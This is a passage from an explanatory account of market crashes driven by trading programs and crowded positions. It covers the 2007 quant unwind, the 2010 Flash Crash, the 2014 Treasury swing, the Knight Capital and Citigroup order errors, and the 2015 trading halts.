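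Spreading money over hundreds of shares offered little protection because the other funds held many of the same ones. *Trading with the Crowd* (2021) cites theoretical work in which distressed selling itself creates correlations between assets, so estimates from calmer periods will miss them.

The strategy also looked less risky than it was, because the funds dampened price movements by buying shares that had fallen and shorting shares that had risen. The lower volatility seemed to justify more leverage. A manager who suspected that the risk was understated had little reason to cut borrowing alone, because the fund would have earned less than its rivals for as long as markets stayed calm.

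In hindsight, the strategy's falling returns and the growing amount of money invested in it were warnings. Market-neutral funds and the broader group of funds that bought and shorted shares held over $160bn of investors' money at the start of 2007. But managers could not have learned from those figures which positions other funds held or how soon those funds would have to sell.

### Measuring a crowded position

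Later researchers have tried to measure crowding, the concentration of many investors in the same positions or trades. This is difficult because every purchase has a matching sale, so *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) tests whether orders in the market as a whole follow the signals that a common strategy would generate. If they follow them closely, many traders are probably acting on those signals. The study's estimates of trading costs suggest that simple versions of the best-known strategies were close to the point where additional investment would eliminate their profits.

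*Radical Complexity* (2021) likewise defines crowding by correlated trades instead of shared holdings. Traders who all buy at once push up the price they all pay, and this cost can consume the whole profit even if the signal is right. Shared holdings alone reveal little about when investors trade, since the most crowded position of all, according to the essay, is owning the stock market. But holdings matter a great deal in a forced sale, because two funds may trade on different days for years and still have to sell the same shares on the same afternoon if both reach their loss limits.

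*Model-Free Market Risk Hedging Using Crowding Networks* (2023) builds a network from the shares that funds hold in larger or smaller amounts than a benchmark, and scores each share's crowding by its place in that network. The most crowded fifth of shares clearly underperformed the less crowded groups on average. However, poor average returns do not measure crash risk, and the most crowded group also contained many small, volatile companies.

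The 2007 pattern partly recurred in the pandemic sell-off of 2020. Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Investors Ditch Misfiring Quant Trade Losing Billions* (2020) reports that many market-neutral funds had to reduce their positions near the worst point and so missed much of the rebound.

By 2026 the concern had shifted to multi-strategy firms, which divide their money among many teams that trade independently. The ten largest control gross assets of about $2.2trn, according to Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds*. Many make a team start closing positions after it loses 5%, and may shut it down after it loses 7.5%. At the leverage in the 2007 simulation, a 1.25% loss on the positions would reach the first limit. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Worries Grow That Hedge Fund Crowding May Amplify Risk in Crisis* described a scenario by the hedge fund Adapt Investment Managers in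 which a small team's liquidation causes larger teams at other firms with the same trade to liquidate too. Antoine Bracq of R-Squared Global replied that central risk teams with tight, real-time limits have made a concentrated collapse much less likely. But the limits that protect each firm would also make teams at different firms sell together.

Between 22 June and early July, quantitative funds lost a quarter of their gains for the year, partly through bets against crowded markets, according to Goldman Sachs figures in CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026). In October, strategies that should have been independent lost money together. According to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026), Greg Eisner, who runs the quantitative fund Engineers Gate, told clients that funds repeatedly rush out of the same positions at once in times of stress.

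On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. Hindustan Times said the funds were not to blame, citing data from the bank UBS that showed they had sold more on six days in the previous month. Goldman Sachs judged that their selling had contributed to the recent turmoil, according to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026). These accounts could both be right, because the UBS figures compare one day's sales with those of earlier days, and several weeks of selling may already have lowered prices and left fewer buyers. Neither account shows how much of the fall the funds caused, and the index is weaker evidence than it was in 2007 because this time many other investors had their own reasons to sell.

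## 6 May 2010: the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 fell more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered nearly all of it within half an hour. At its lowest point the Dow was almost 1,000 points, about 9%, below the previous day's close. No news could explain the fall or the recovery, and traders soon called the episode the Flash Crash.

The main account of the day is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. It traces the crash to one large sale and to the way other firms' programs responded. Researchers have since disputed how much the sale mattered.

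### A hedge worth $4.1bn

Investors were already nervous that day because they feared that the Greek debt crisis would spread. By 2:30 pm (all times are Eastern), E-mini futures had fallen almost 3% from the previous close, and offers to buy them had shrunk from nearly $6bn in the early morning to $2.65bn. The E-mini is a smaller, fully electronic version of the S&P 500 future that portfolio insurers sold in 1987, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

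At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1bn, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, because its traders placed some orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

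The selling could go so fast because trading was so heavy. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that on the three previous days, traders exchanged an average of about 2.4 million E-mini contracts a day between 9:30 and 4:15, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace, a rule to sell 9% of volume would sell about 530 contracts a minute and take two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000.

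### Volume without new buyers

If the market trades 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. This volume rule seems cautious because heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to trade, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price.

Trading volume counts a contract each time it trades. Suppose that fast traders buy contracts from the program and trade them among themselves until the minute's volume reaches 200,000. The program then sells 9% of that volume, or 18,000 contracts, even though no new buyers have entered the market. Those sales give the fast traders more contracts to trade among themselves, which raises the volume again.

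Let B be the number of contracts that others would trade in a minute without the program, and let h be the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, counting the sale itself. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (B + hS) in the next. When 0.09h is below 1, its sales settle at

S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09h).

This has the same form as the feedback formula for prices, with 0.09h in place of the gain g. With B at 100,000, the results are:

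| Trades per contract sold (h) | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 |
| 5 | 16,400 |
| 10 | 90,000 |
| 12 | rises every minute |

Nobody has published a value of h for that afternoon, and in practice the program stops once it has sold its 75,000 contracts. The arithmetic still shows that the rule was flawed because it made the program sell faster when intermediaries traded more with one another, which they do most when they are trying to get rid of contracts. A program that sold a fixed share of the waiting buy orders would have slowed down as buyers left.

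### From 2:41 to 2:45:33

At first the market absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders, slower intermediaries and long-term investors each bought some of the contracts. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, the largest exchange-traded fund (a basket of assets that trades like a single share) that tracks the index. As in 1987, their trades spread the selling from Chicago to New York.

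By about 2:41 the high-frequency traders had accumulated some 3,300 contracts, and they started to sell. Over the next four minutes they reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts while trading nearly 140,000, a third of the market's volume. The E-mini fell 3% in that time.

The CFTC and SEC describe what came next as a "hot potato" effect, in which fast traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. That implies a total volume of about 55,000 contracts in 14 seconds. By 2:45:28 the book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. Nine percent of the volume in those 14 seconds is about 5,000 contracts, nearly five times the remaining buy orders.

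At 2:45:28 an exchange safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The system suspended trading whenever a chain of stop orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, a little over half a per cent. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, and the market then reopened with an auction that matched the waiting orders at one price.

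Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 as prices recovered. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

### Trades at one cent and $100,000

The worst prices came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms that trade individual shares had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that a person could check what was happening. Those people had reason to be careful, because their price data might be wrong, there might be news they hadn't seen, and the exchanges might later cancel some of the trades. Cancellations are particularly dangerous for a market maker. If it buys a share at $10 and resells it at $38, and the exchange cancels only the purchase, it has sold a share it doesn't own. Some firms widened their spreads, some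 cut the amounts they offered and some left the market.

The wholesale brokers that normally fill small investors' orders from their own accounts also began sending many of those orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were left. Small investors' stop orders added to the selling. Market makers required to display a price at all times often did so with stub quotes, which were offers to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000 that they never expected anyone to accept. Once sell orders had used up every serious offer to buy a share, the next sell orders traded at the stub price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had been worth about $40 and briefly traded at one cent. Some buy orders reached the stub quotes to sell and traded at close to $100,000 a share.

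Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges canceled these trades that evening. In slides presented later in May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) counted 326 securities, almost 70% of them exchange-traded funds. The 60% threshold was set after the event, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The Dow closed down 347 points.

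Regulators later introduced price limits on single shares, along with rules that make brokers check orders before they reach an exchange.

### The fast traders kept to their usual limits

Kirilenko and colleagues tested the suspicion that high-frequency traders had changed their behavior when prices fell. They used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identify the account on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded. From the first three days, they identified the accounts that bought and sold all day while keeping their positions small. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. They then examined how the same accounts traded during the crash.

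The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. While the E-mini was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, roughly six times the combined maximum of the two groups of intermediaries. Traders in a fourth group, whose positions swing more widely, bought most of the difference and were probably selling shares at the same time as a hedge.

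Kirilenko and colleagues also measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The Market Makers bought when the price fell and sold when it rose, as a textbook market maker does, but the High Frequency Traders did the opposite. They were also good at trading just before the price moved. On the three earlier days they accounted for 34% of all purchases that took up an existing offer to sell. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts sold at a given price before the price rose, and 15% for the first 100 at the new price. This fits a strategy of accepting offers before slower traders can cancel them.

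During the crash, the relationship between holdings and prices changed for the Market Makers, but for the High Frequency Traders it was statistically indistinguishable from that of the days before as prices fell.

This result suggests that the fast traders did nothing new that afternoon, and people have read it as clearing them. However, their usual behaviour included a limit on how much they would hold. On a calm day the limit is harmless, because a long-term buyer soon buys the contracts from them. When one seller has 75,000 contracts to sell, a group that will hold only 4,000 has to pass the rest on. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 draft, more bluntly than in the published paper, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

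The test also has weaknesses. The falling phase lasted only 808 seconds, and the most important 15 seconds have little effect on a regression over that period, so the test could have missed a brief change in behavior. The records also contain only completed trades, so the test could not measure how many offers the fast traders canceled, which would be the most useful thing to know about a market whose depth fell by 99%.

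### When the link between markets fails

Arbitrage normally gives an E-mini seller access to buyers of SPY and of the shares in the index, as well as buyers of E-minis. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, suggest that this link broke just before the steepest part of the fall, which left the seller dependent on E-mini buyers alone.

Their evidence is that prices for the same thing diverged. Seconds before the crash, the best offers to buy and sell the S&P 500 through the E-mini and through SPY no longer matched, and the same happened between exchanges for the 31 index members that fell hardest. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, gives the example of 3M, whose price on the BATS exchange began to diverge from its price on other exchanges right before it plunged. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose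 prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

The gap then grew until, at its widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. In an ordinary market, the chance to make such a large profit at almost no risk would last a fraction of a second. This one persisted while the fund company sold most of its 75,000 contracts. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the company lost between $98.6m and $229.8m as a result, or between 2.4% and 5.6% of the value of the sale, which would make it the crash's largest known victim.

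When the link between markets breaks, market depth (D in the feedback formula) falls because only one market's buyers can absorb the selling. This also happened on the afternoon of 19 October 1987.

The reason the link broke is less clear. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". The divergence in prices seconds before the crash could have helped to cause it, but arbitrageurs might instead have withdrawn because the crash was already under way. Arbitrage is dangerous when prices move fast, since the second half of the trade may go through at a much worse price than the first. The link also did not fail completely or from the start. The CFTC and SEC found that arbitrageurs carried the selling into the share market, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who were probably arbitrageurs took up most of the gap between what long-term sellers sold and what long-term buyers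 bought. These accounts fit together best if arbitrage worked until shortly before 2:45 and then failed.

### The argument over the large seller

The official report did not name the fund company, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, a long-established mutual fund manager in Kansas, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Before the report came out, the firm had defended itself in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. It argued that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that it was one of some 250 firms in the market during the sell-off.

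The 1% figure is accurate but a poor guide to the sale's effect on the price. Much of the 5.7 million came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, and the firm completed its sale within 20 minutes. It is fairer to compare the sale with how much others were willing to hold. It was more than ten times the most that all the intermediaries together ever held. The firm's position also changed by more that day than any other E-mini trader's had on any day that year.

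A second defense, from the data firm Nanex, is that the program never submitted an order that would execute at once. If so, it only posted offers and waited, and other sellers must have pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's trading records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available, and half were limit orders, which specify a price. The records deserve more weight than Nanex's inference from public data. Still, because the program specified a price for half of its orders, "without regard to price" overstates how aggressively it sold.

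The size of the sale is a better argument for the defense. Usual E-mini trading of 2.4 million contracts a day comes to about $120bn in 2005 dollars, and the sale was 3.1% of that. Assuming that prices usually moved by 1% a day, the formula that Kyle and Obizhaeva used for the crash of 1987 predicts a fall of about 0.9%. The E-mini fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause. The formula therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the decline, compared with between a third and a half in 1987.

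The formula assumes a normal pace for a sale of that size, and this sale was faster, which may explain part of the gap. But the selling alone doesn't easily explain the market's fall, because the program sold 35,000 contracts while the price collapsed and then 40,000, in much less time, while it rose. If the amount sold had determined the price, the fall should have continued after 2:45:33. The difference was that trading had stopped for five seconds and buyers had come back.

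A single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers attracted by low prices might have returned anyway, but it suggests that the sale was dangerous because of the state of the market at the time. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took a similar view in *Crash Cart* (2010), writing that "there was no one culprit" and pointing to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the sale, as well as to the sale itself.

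### A disputed warning signal

If market makers leave because they are losing money to better-informed traders, it might be possible to detect the danger as it builds. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN) as a measure of order-flow toxicity, their term for the risk that market makers are unknowingly trading at a loss.

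To calculate it, one divides the day's trading into buckets of equal volume, estimates from price movements how much of each bucket buyers started and how much sellers started, and averages the imbalance over the last n buckets:

VPIN = average of |buying − selling| / bucket size.

If sellers initiate 7,000 of the 10,000 contracts in a bucket and buyers initiate the other 3,000, the imbalance is 0.4. Buckets fill faster when trading is heavy, so the measure updates more often. Easley and his co-authors found that the measure was abnormally high in the hours before the crash.

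Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disagreed in 2014. By their calculation, VPIN peaked after the crash, and its apparent power to predict turbulence came mostly from a mechanical link with trading volume, which anyone can observe directly. VPIN's inventors replied that their critics had not computed the measure as designed. The answer depends heavily on how one sorts trades into buying and selling, which is itself a reason not to build a safeguard on VPIN.

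The measure also doesn't distinguish hedgers from insiders, because it captures only how one-sided orders are. The fund company's orders were one-sided, but it sold because of a common worry about Europe, and nothing suggests that it knew more than the people who bought from it. Buyers in Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash also fail to distinguish hedging from informed selling.

### The spoofer in west London

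In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. He had used a program to spoof the market by placing orders he intended to cancel. The program kept large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them whenever the price came near, so they almost never traded. These orders made selling interest look heavy, which led other traders and their programs to lower their prices, and Sarao profited from the movement. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

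According to the charges, the program ran for more than two hours on 6 May, with sell orders worth up to about $200m, at times a fifth or more of all sell orders in the book. The CFTC said this contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders that preceded the crash. This is plausible, because buyers who see a large volume of sell orders have reason to wait.

Sarao probably made a thin market somewhat thinner, but there is little support for a larger claim. His program had stopped by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without causing a crash. His orders were also small next to a $4.1bn sale that really took place. The official 2010 report, which drew on the exchange's records, did not mention him.

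### 15 October 2014: a round trip in US government bonds

Every account so far includes a large seller, even those that play down its role. The market for US Treasury bonds offers a case without one. Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015), an article on the New York Fed's blog, put its size at $12.7trn, and investors around the world use Treasury prices as a benchmark for other assets.

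On 15 October 2014 the Census Bureau published retail sales figures for September at 8:30 am. They were slightly worse than expected, and bond yields fell. (A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it falls when the price rises.) Between 9:33 and 9:39 the yield on the ten-year bond dropped 16 basis points, and by 9:45 it was back where it started. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, a set of slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and other officials who investigated the day, describes this move as happening in the apparent absence of news. The price of the bond must have risen by about 1.4% and fallen again, which is small compared with the Flash Crash but very large for six minutes in a government bond. Over the day the yield ranged over 37 basis points and ended only 6 below its opening level, according to the law firm Proskauer.

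Five agencies, including the U.S. Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, studied confidential trading records and published a Joint Staff Report in July 2015 (U.S. Treasury, 2015). They found no "clear, single cause" but identified three developments that probably contributed: investors were changing their positions and their view of global risk, the order book had become thinner, and order flow and the way firms supplied liquidity had changed.

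The first of these refers partly to investors who had bet on rising yields. When yields fell after the retail figures, they bought bonds to close their bets, which pushed yields down further. Among the firms that supply liquidity, banks protected themselves by widening their spreads, while high-frequency firms did so by offering smaller amounts at spreads they kept narrow. Trading volume still reached a record, and the agencies noted a good deal of self-trading, in which two programs of the same firm trade with each other. As in the E-mini, volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb.

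When investigators who have the records find no single cause for a move, they have good grounds for saying that no one order was to blame, but many smaller orders in the same direction can start a move just as one large order can. The total fall is s / (1 − g), where s is the first shock and g is the gain, so a 5% fall can come from a first shock of 2.5% with a gain of 0.5 or from one of 0.25% with a gain of 0.95. The Flash Crash had both a large first sale and a high gain. In October 2014 the first push was smaller and spread over many investors, so most of the movement must have come from the market's response.

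A crash can start without an unusually large order. In April 2013, as Yueshen recalls in the INSEAD Knowledge article, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged for a few minutes before traders learned that the report was false.

A large seller is therefore enough to set off a crash when the market is thin, but a crash can also happen without one. A limit on the speed of large orders would probably have reduced the damage on 6 May 2010, but it would have done little on 15 October 2014, when there was no such order.

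## Knight Capital and Citigroup: a faulty order meets working algorithms

In the cases so far, most programs did what their owners had built them to do, and the trouble came from how they affected one another. A program can also malfunction. A firm can find a faulty program by testing it alone, whereas harmful interactions between sound programs appear only when they run together. But once a faulty order enters the market, working programs respond to it, and their responses can turn one firm's mistake into a general fall in prices. This probably happened in Europe in May 2022, after a trader at Citigroup typed a number into the wrong field. In August 2012, a broken program at the US broker Knight Capital made more than four million unwanted trades, but Knight bore most of the damage.

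### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, the fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. SMARS split each customer's order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send child orders for 100 at a time. It had to keep count of the shares already bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

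A function called Power Peg had once kept this count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the count to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after a customer's order was filled, but nothing activated it for seven years.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the installation. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

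On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders had been filled, but SMARS never received that information. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight was left with long positions of $3.5bn in 80 stocks and short positions of $3.15bn in 74 others. It lost more than $460m.

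The most direct safeguard would have been to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If customers have asked for 1,000 shares and the program has bought 1,100, something is wrong, and the firm can stop the program before it knows the cause. Knight had no such check. Its main controls examined orders before they reached SMARS, when nothing was wrong with them. A cap on how far an order's price could differ from the market price did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

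Knight also had no automatic stop based on its total position. The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a limit of $2m, but orders continued after the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

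Knight had a warning from a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to post prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5m. Knight corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Why most of the damage stayed with Knight

Knight's trades affected other investors, giving some worse prices than they would otherwise have received and others better ones. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, its share was above 50% and the price moved more than 10%. The SEC did not describe a comparable move in the market as a whole.

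One reason is that Knight was buying some shares and shorting others. Its positions added up to $6.65bn, more than the $4.1bn sale that preceded the Flash Crash, but the difference between the two sides was only $350m. Its purchases pushed some prices up while its short sales pushed others down, as happened when the market-neutral funds closed their positions in August 2007. Funds that sell when the index falls therefore had little reason to react.

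In 2007 the selling spread because many leveraged funds held the same positions. Which 154 stocks Knight traded depended on which customer orders reached the faulty code, so probably few other firms held a matching portfolio. Traders who saw a share jump 10% without news could also profit by selling it to Knight, which would have slowed the rise. The SEC's order doesn't trace other firms' trades, so these explanations are inferences from Knight's positions.

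The error could still have spread through Knight's own finances. According to the SEC's order, the loss caused significant problems with the minimum capital Knight had to hold as a broker. Its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO in July 2013. If Knight had failed suddenly, the market would have lost a firm involved in a tenth of US share trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12m penalty, its first under a 2010 rule on brokers' controls, and an official said that Knight's violations had "put both the firm and the markets at risk".

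### From $58m to $444bn

The Citigroup error began on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, when a trader in London wanted to hedge part of a client's trade by selling $58m of European shares. The order system let traders enter either the value of a basket of shares or the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444bn.

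The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), by the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises UK markets, follows the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | $58m |
| Basket the trader entered | $444bn |
| Orders blocked before they reached the execution algorithm | $255bn |
| Orders passed to the algorithm | $189bn |
| Orders that began to trade and were then suspended | $163bn |
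| Shares sold before cancellation | $1.4bn |

The trader looked at a field that normally displayed the basket's total value. But a price feed was down, and the system substituted a price of −1, so the field read −58 million. This looked like the intended sale of $58m. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode most of them with one click, but could not override the fixed limits of $2bn and 200 million shares per stock, which stopped $248bn of the orders. Because these limits applied to each stock separately, a very large basket could get through if it was spread over enough stocks. Citigroup's New York desk had had a fixed limit on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4bn by 2022, but the London desk had none. London's system did have a warning for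 baskets over $100m, but without the price feed it showed only that the total was unavailable. A final box showed the remaining total of about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK". The system rejected another $7bn because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday.

The other $189bn went to an algorithm designed to sell over the rest of the day at close to the volume-weighted average price. It divided each order into slices based on how much of the stock usually trades at each time of day. The program in the Flash Crash instead sold a share of current volume, so it sped up when other firms traded more.

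The FCA found that the algorithm performed as Citigroup expected. Unlike Knight's Power Peg, it worked as designed, but the order it was given was thousands of times too large. Slicing kept the sales below 1% of the $189bn, but the slices were still huge because every order exceeded 95% of the stock's average daily volume. Spread over a normal day, an order that size would make one seller responsible for about half of all trading in the stock. Citigroup's sales averaged about $100m a minute, more than the trader had meant to sell in total.

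Neither of the teams monitoring such orders stopped the sale. The usual monitoring desk was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the sale had ended. The trader found the error at 9:07 while checking a junior colleague's booking and canceled the orders at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after they began trading.

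The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them. A missing price in one of Citigroup's systems had made a warning in another useless.

### The fall in Stockholm and across Europe

The MSCI Europe ex UK index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that the OMX Stockholm 30, an index of large Swedish companies, dropped as much as 8% in five minutes and that European shares briefly lost €300bn in value. Shares soon recovered most of the loss. The Stockholm index closed 1.9% down, according to City A.M.'s *Citi trader error sparks flash crash in European markets*.

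The first reports linked the error to Sweden. *Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge* (Jacobsen, Skydsgaard and Cruise, 2022) cites a source who said it involved an index of Swedish companies. The regulators, who had Citigroup's records, found that the basket covered 13 countries. The choice of index therefore doesn't explain why Stockholm fell so much further than other markets, and neither regulator offers another explanation.

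Bloomberg estimated that liquidity was about a quarter below normal that morning because of the UK holiday. Under the feedback formula, a reduction of that size can more than double the fall in prices. In an invented example, a sale normally lowers prices by 1% directly and the gain is 0.6, so the total fall is 2.5%. With a quarter less depth, the same sale directly lowers prices by 1.33% and the gain rises to 0.8, so the total fall is 6.7%.

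Citigroup's sales alone were probably too small to explain the fall in Stockholm. Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges handled €378m of trades in the eight minutes from 9:57 local time (8:57 in London), about five times the average. Normal trading was therefore about €4.8bn a day, so Citigroup can have sold at most 8% of a normal day's volume on those exchanges in that time. If prices usually move 1.5% to 2% a day, the formula that Kyle and Obizhaeva used for the 1987 crash predicts a fall of 1% to 2%, which is at most a quarter of the actual fall in the index.

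As in the Flash Crash, the speed of the sale and the thin market may explain part of the gap, and selling by other firms could explain the rest. John Plassard of the investment firm Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the problem was less the mistake itself than "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". The exchange said that algorithms accounted for about two-thirds of trading. Plassard's explanation is plausible because a stop order to sell is triggered when the price falls to a set level, whether the fall reflects news or a typing error. But he was an outside commentator, and neither regulator published records of what other firms bought and sold.

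Buyers also had no quick way to tell that the fall was a mistake. While Citigroup's orders were still executing, its covering desk was answering clients' questions about the drop, calling other trading desks and searching the newswires for a cause. If people inside the firm didn't know the cause, buyers elsewhere had good reason to wait. In Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash, a market similarly loses depth when investors see prices fall and suspect bad news.

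The steep drop lasted only a few minutes, but Citigroup's short position was still growing quickly when the trader checked at 9:07. Buyers therefore probably began to return before the selling stopped. Prices in the Flash Crash similarly recovered while the fund company's program was still selling.

### Why only one error moved a whole market

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | about 45 minutes | about 14 minutes |
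| Unwanted positions | $3.5bn bought, $3.15bn sold | $1.4bn sold |
| Net effect | $350m of purchases | $1.4bn of sales |
| Largest reported moves | over 10% in 37 stocks | about 8% in the Stockholm index |
| Firm's loss | over $460m | $48m |

Knight's positions were almost five times as large as Citigroup's and its loss nearly ten times as large, but Citigroup probably had the greater effect on the wider market. All its orders were sales, and they reached a thin market where other firms' programs were likely to sell as prices fell. The number of orders is a poor guide to the danger. In May 2021 a software bug at Citigroup generated more than a million child orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second, and the Prudential Regulation Authority reported no market-wide effect.

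The evidence can't show how much of the difference came from thin trading and how much from other firms' reactions. Separating the two would require trading records that identify each account, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used to study the Flash Crash.

The exchange saw no reason to cancel any of the trades, so any investor whose stop order sold shares near the low had to accept that price, even though the market recovered most of its losses soon afterwards. These investors' losses were in addition to Citigroup's $48m loss.

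## 24 August 2015: trading halts and exchange-traded funds

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges adopted a rule that pauses trading in a single share or fund when its price moves too far within a few minutes. On Monday 24 August 2015, the rule led to 1,278 pauses, compared with 39 on a typical day, and 83% of them were in exchange-traded funds and similar products. The rule worked as designed, unlike the controls at Knight and Citigroup. But so many pauses at once made funds harder to value and hedge, which discouraged buyers, and many of the later pauses interrupted the recovery.

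### How arbitrage keeps a fund near its value

An exchange-traded fund owns a portfolio, and its net asset value is the portfolio's value per fund share. Investors trade fund shares with one another on an exchange, so the share price can differ from the net asset value.

Suppose the holdings are worth $100 and the fund trades at $99. An arbitrageur can buy the fund, short the shares it holds and gain $1 when the two prices meet, much as index arbitrageurs did with futures in 1987. Certain large dealers, called authorized participants, don't have to wait for the prices to meet, because they can exchange fund shares for the underlying shares with the fund company. If the fund trades at $101, they can deliver the underlying shares to the company and sell the new fund shares they receive. Either way, their trades push the fund's price back toward $100.

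A market maker in the fund also adds up the current prices of the holdings. It offers to buy and sell the fund a few cents either side of the total and hedges by trading the holdings, so it needs to know what they are worth and be able to trade them.

### Price bands and pauses

The pausing rule, called limit-up/limit-down, took effect in 2013. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), describes how it worked in 2015. Each share or fund had a reference price, normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes, and nobody could trade it outside a band around that price. For large companies and heavily traded funds priced above $3, the band extended 5% either side. The bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and the last 25.

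With a reference price of $100 and a 5% band, the lowest permitted price is $95 and the highest is $105. If the cheapest offer to sell reaches $95, and the offers at that price are not all bought or cancelled within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes that applies on every exchange. The same rule applies if the highest offer to buy reaches $105. The main exchange then usually reopens trading with an auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price.

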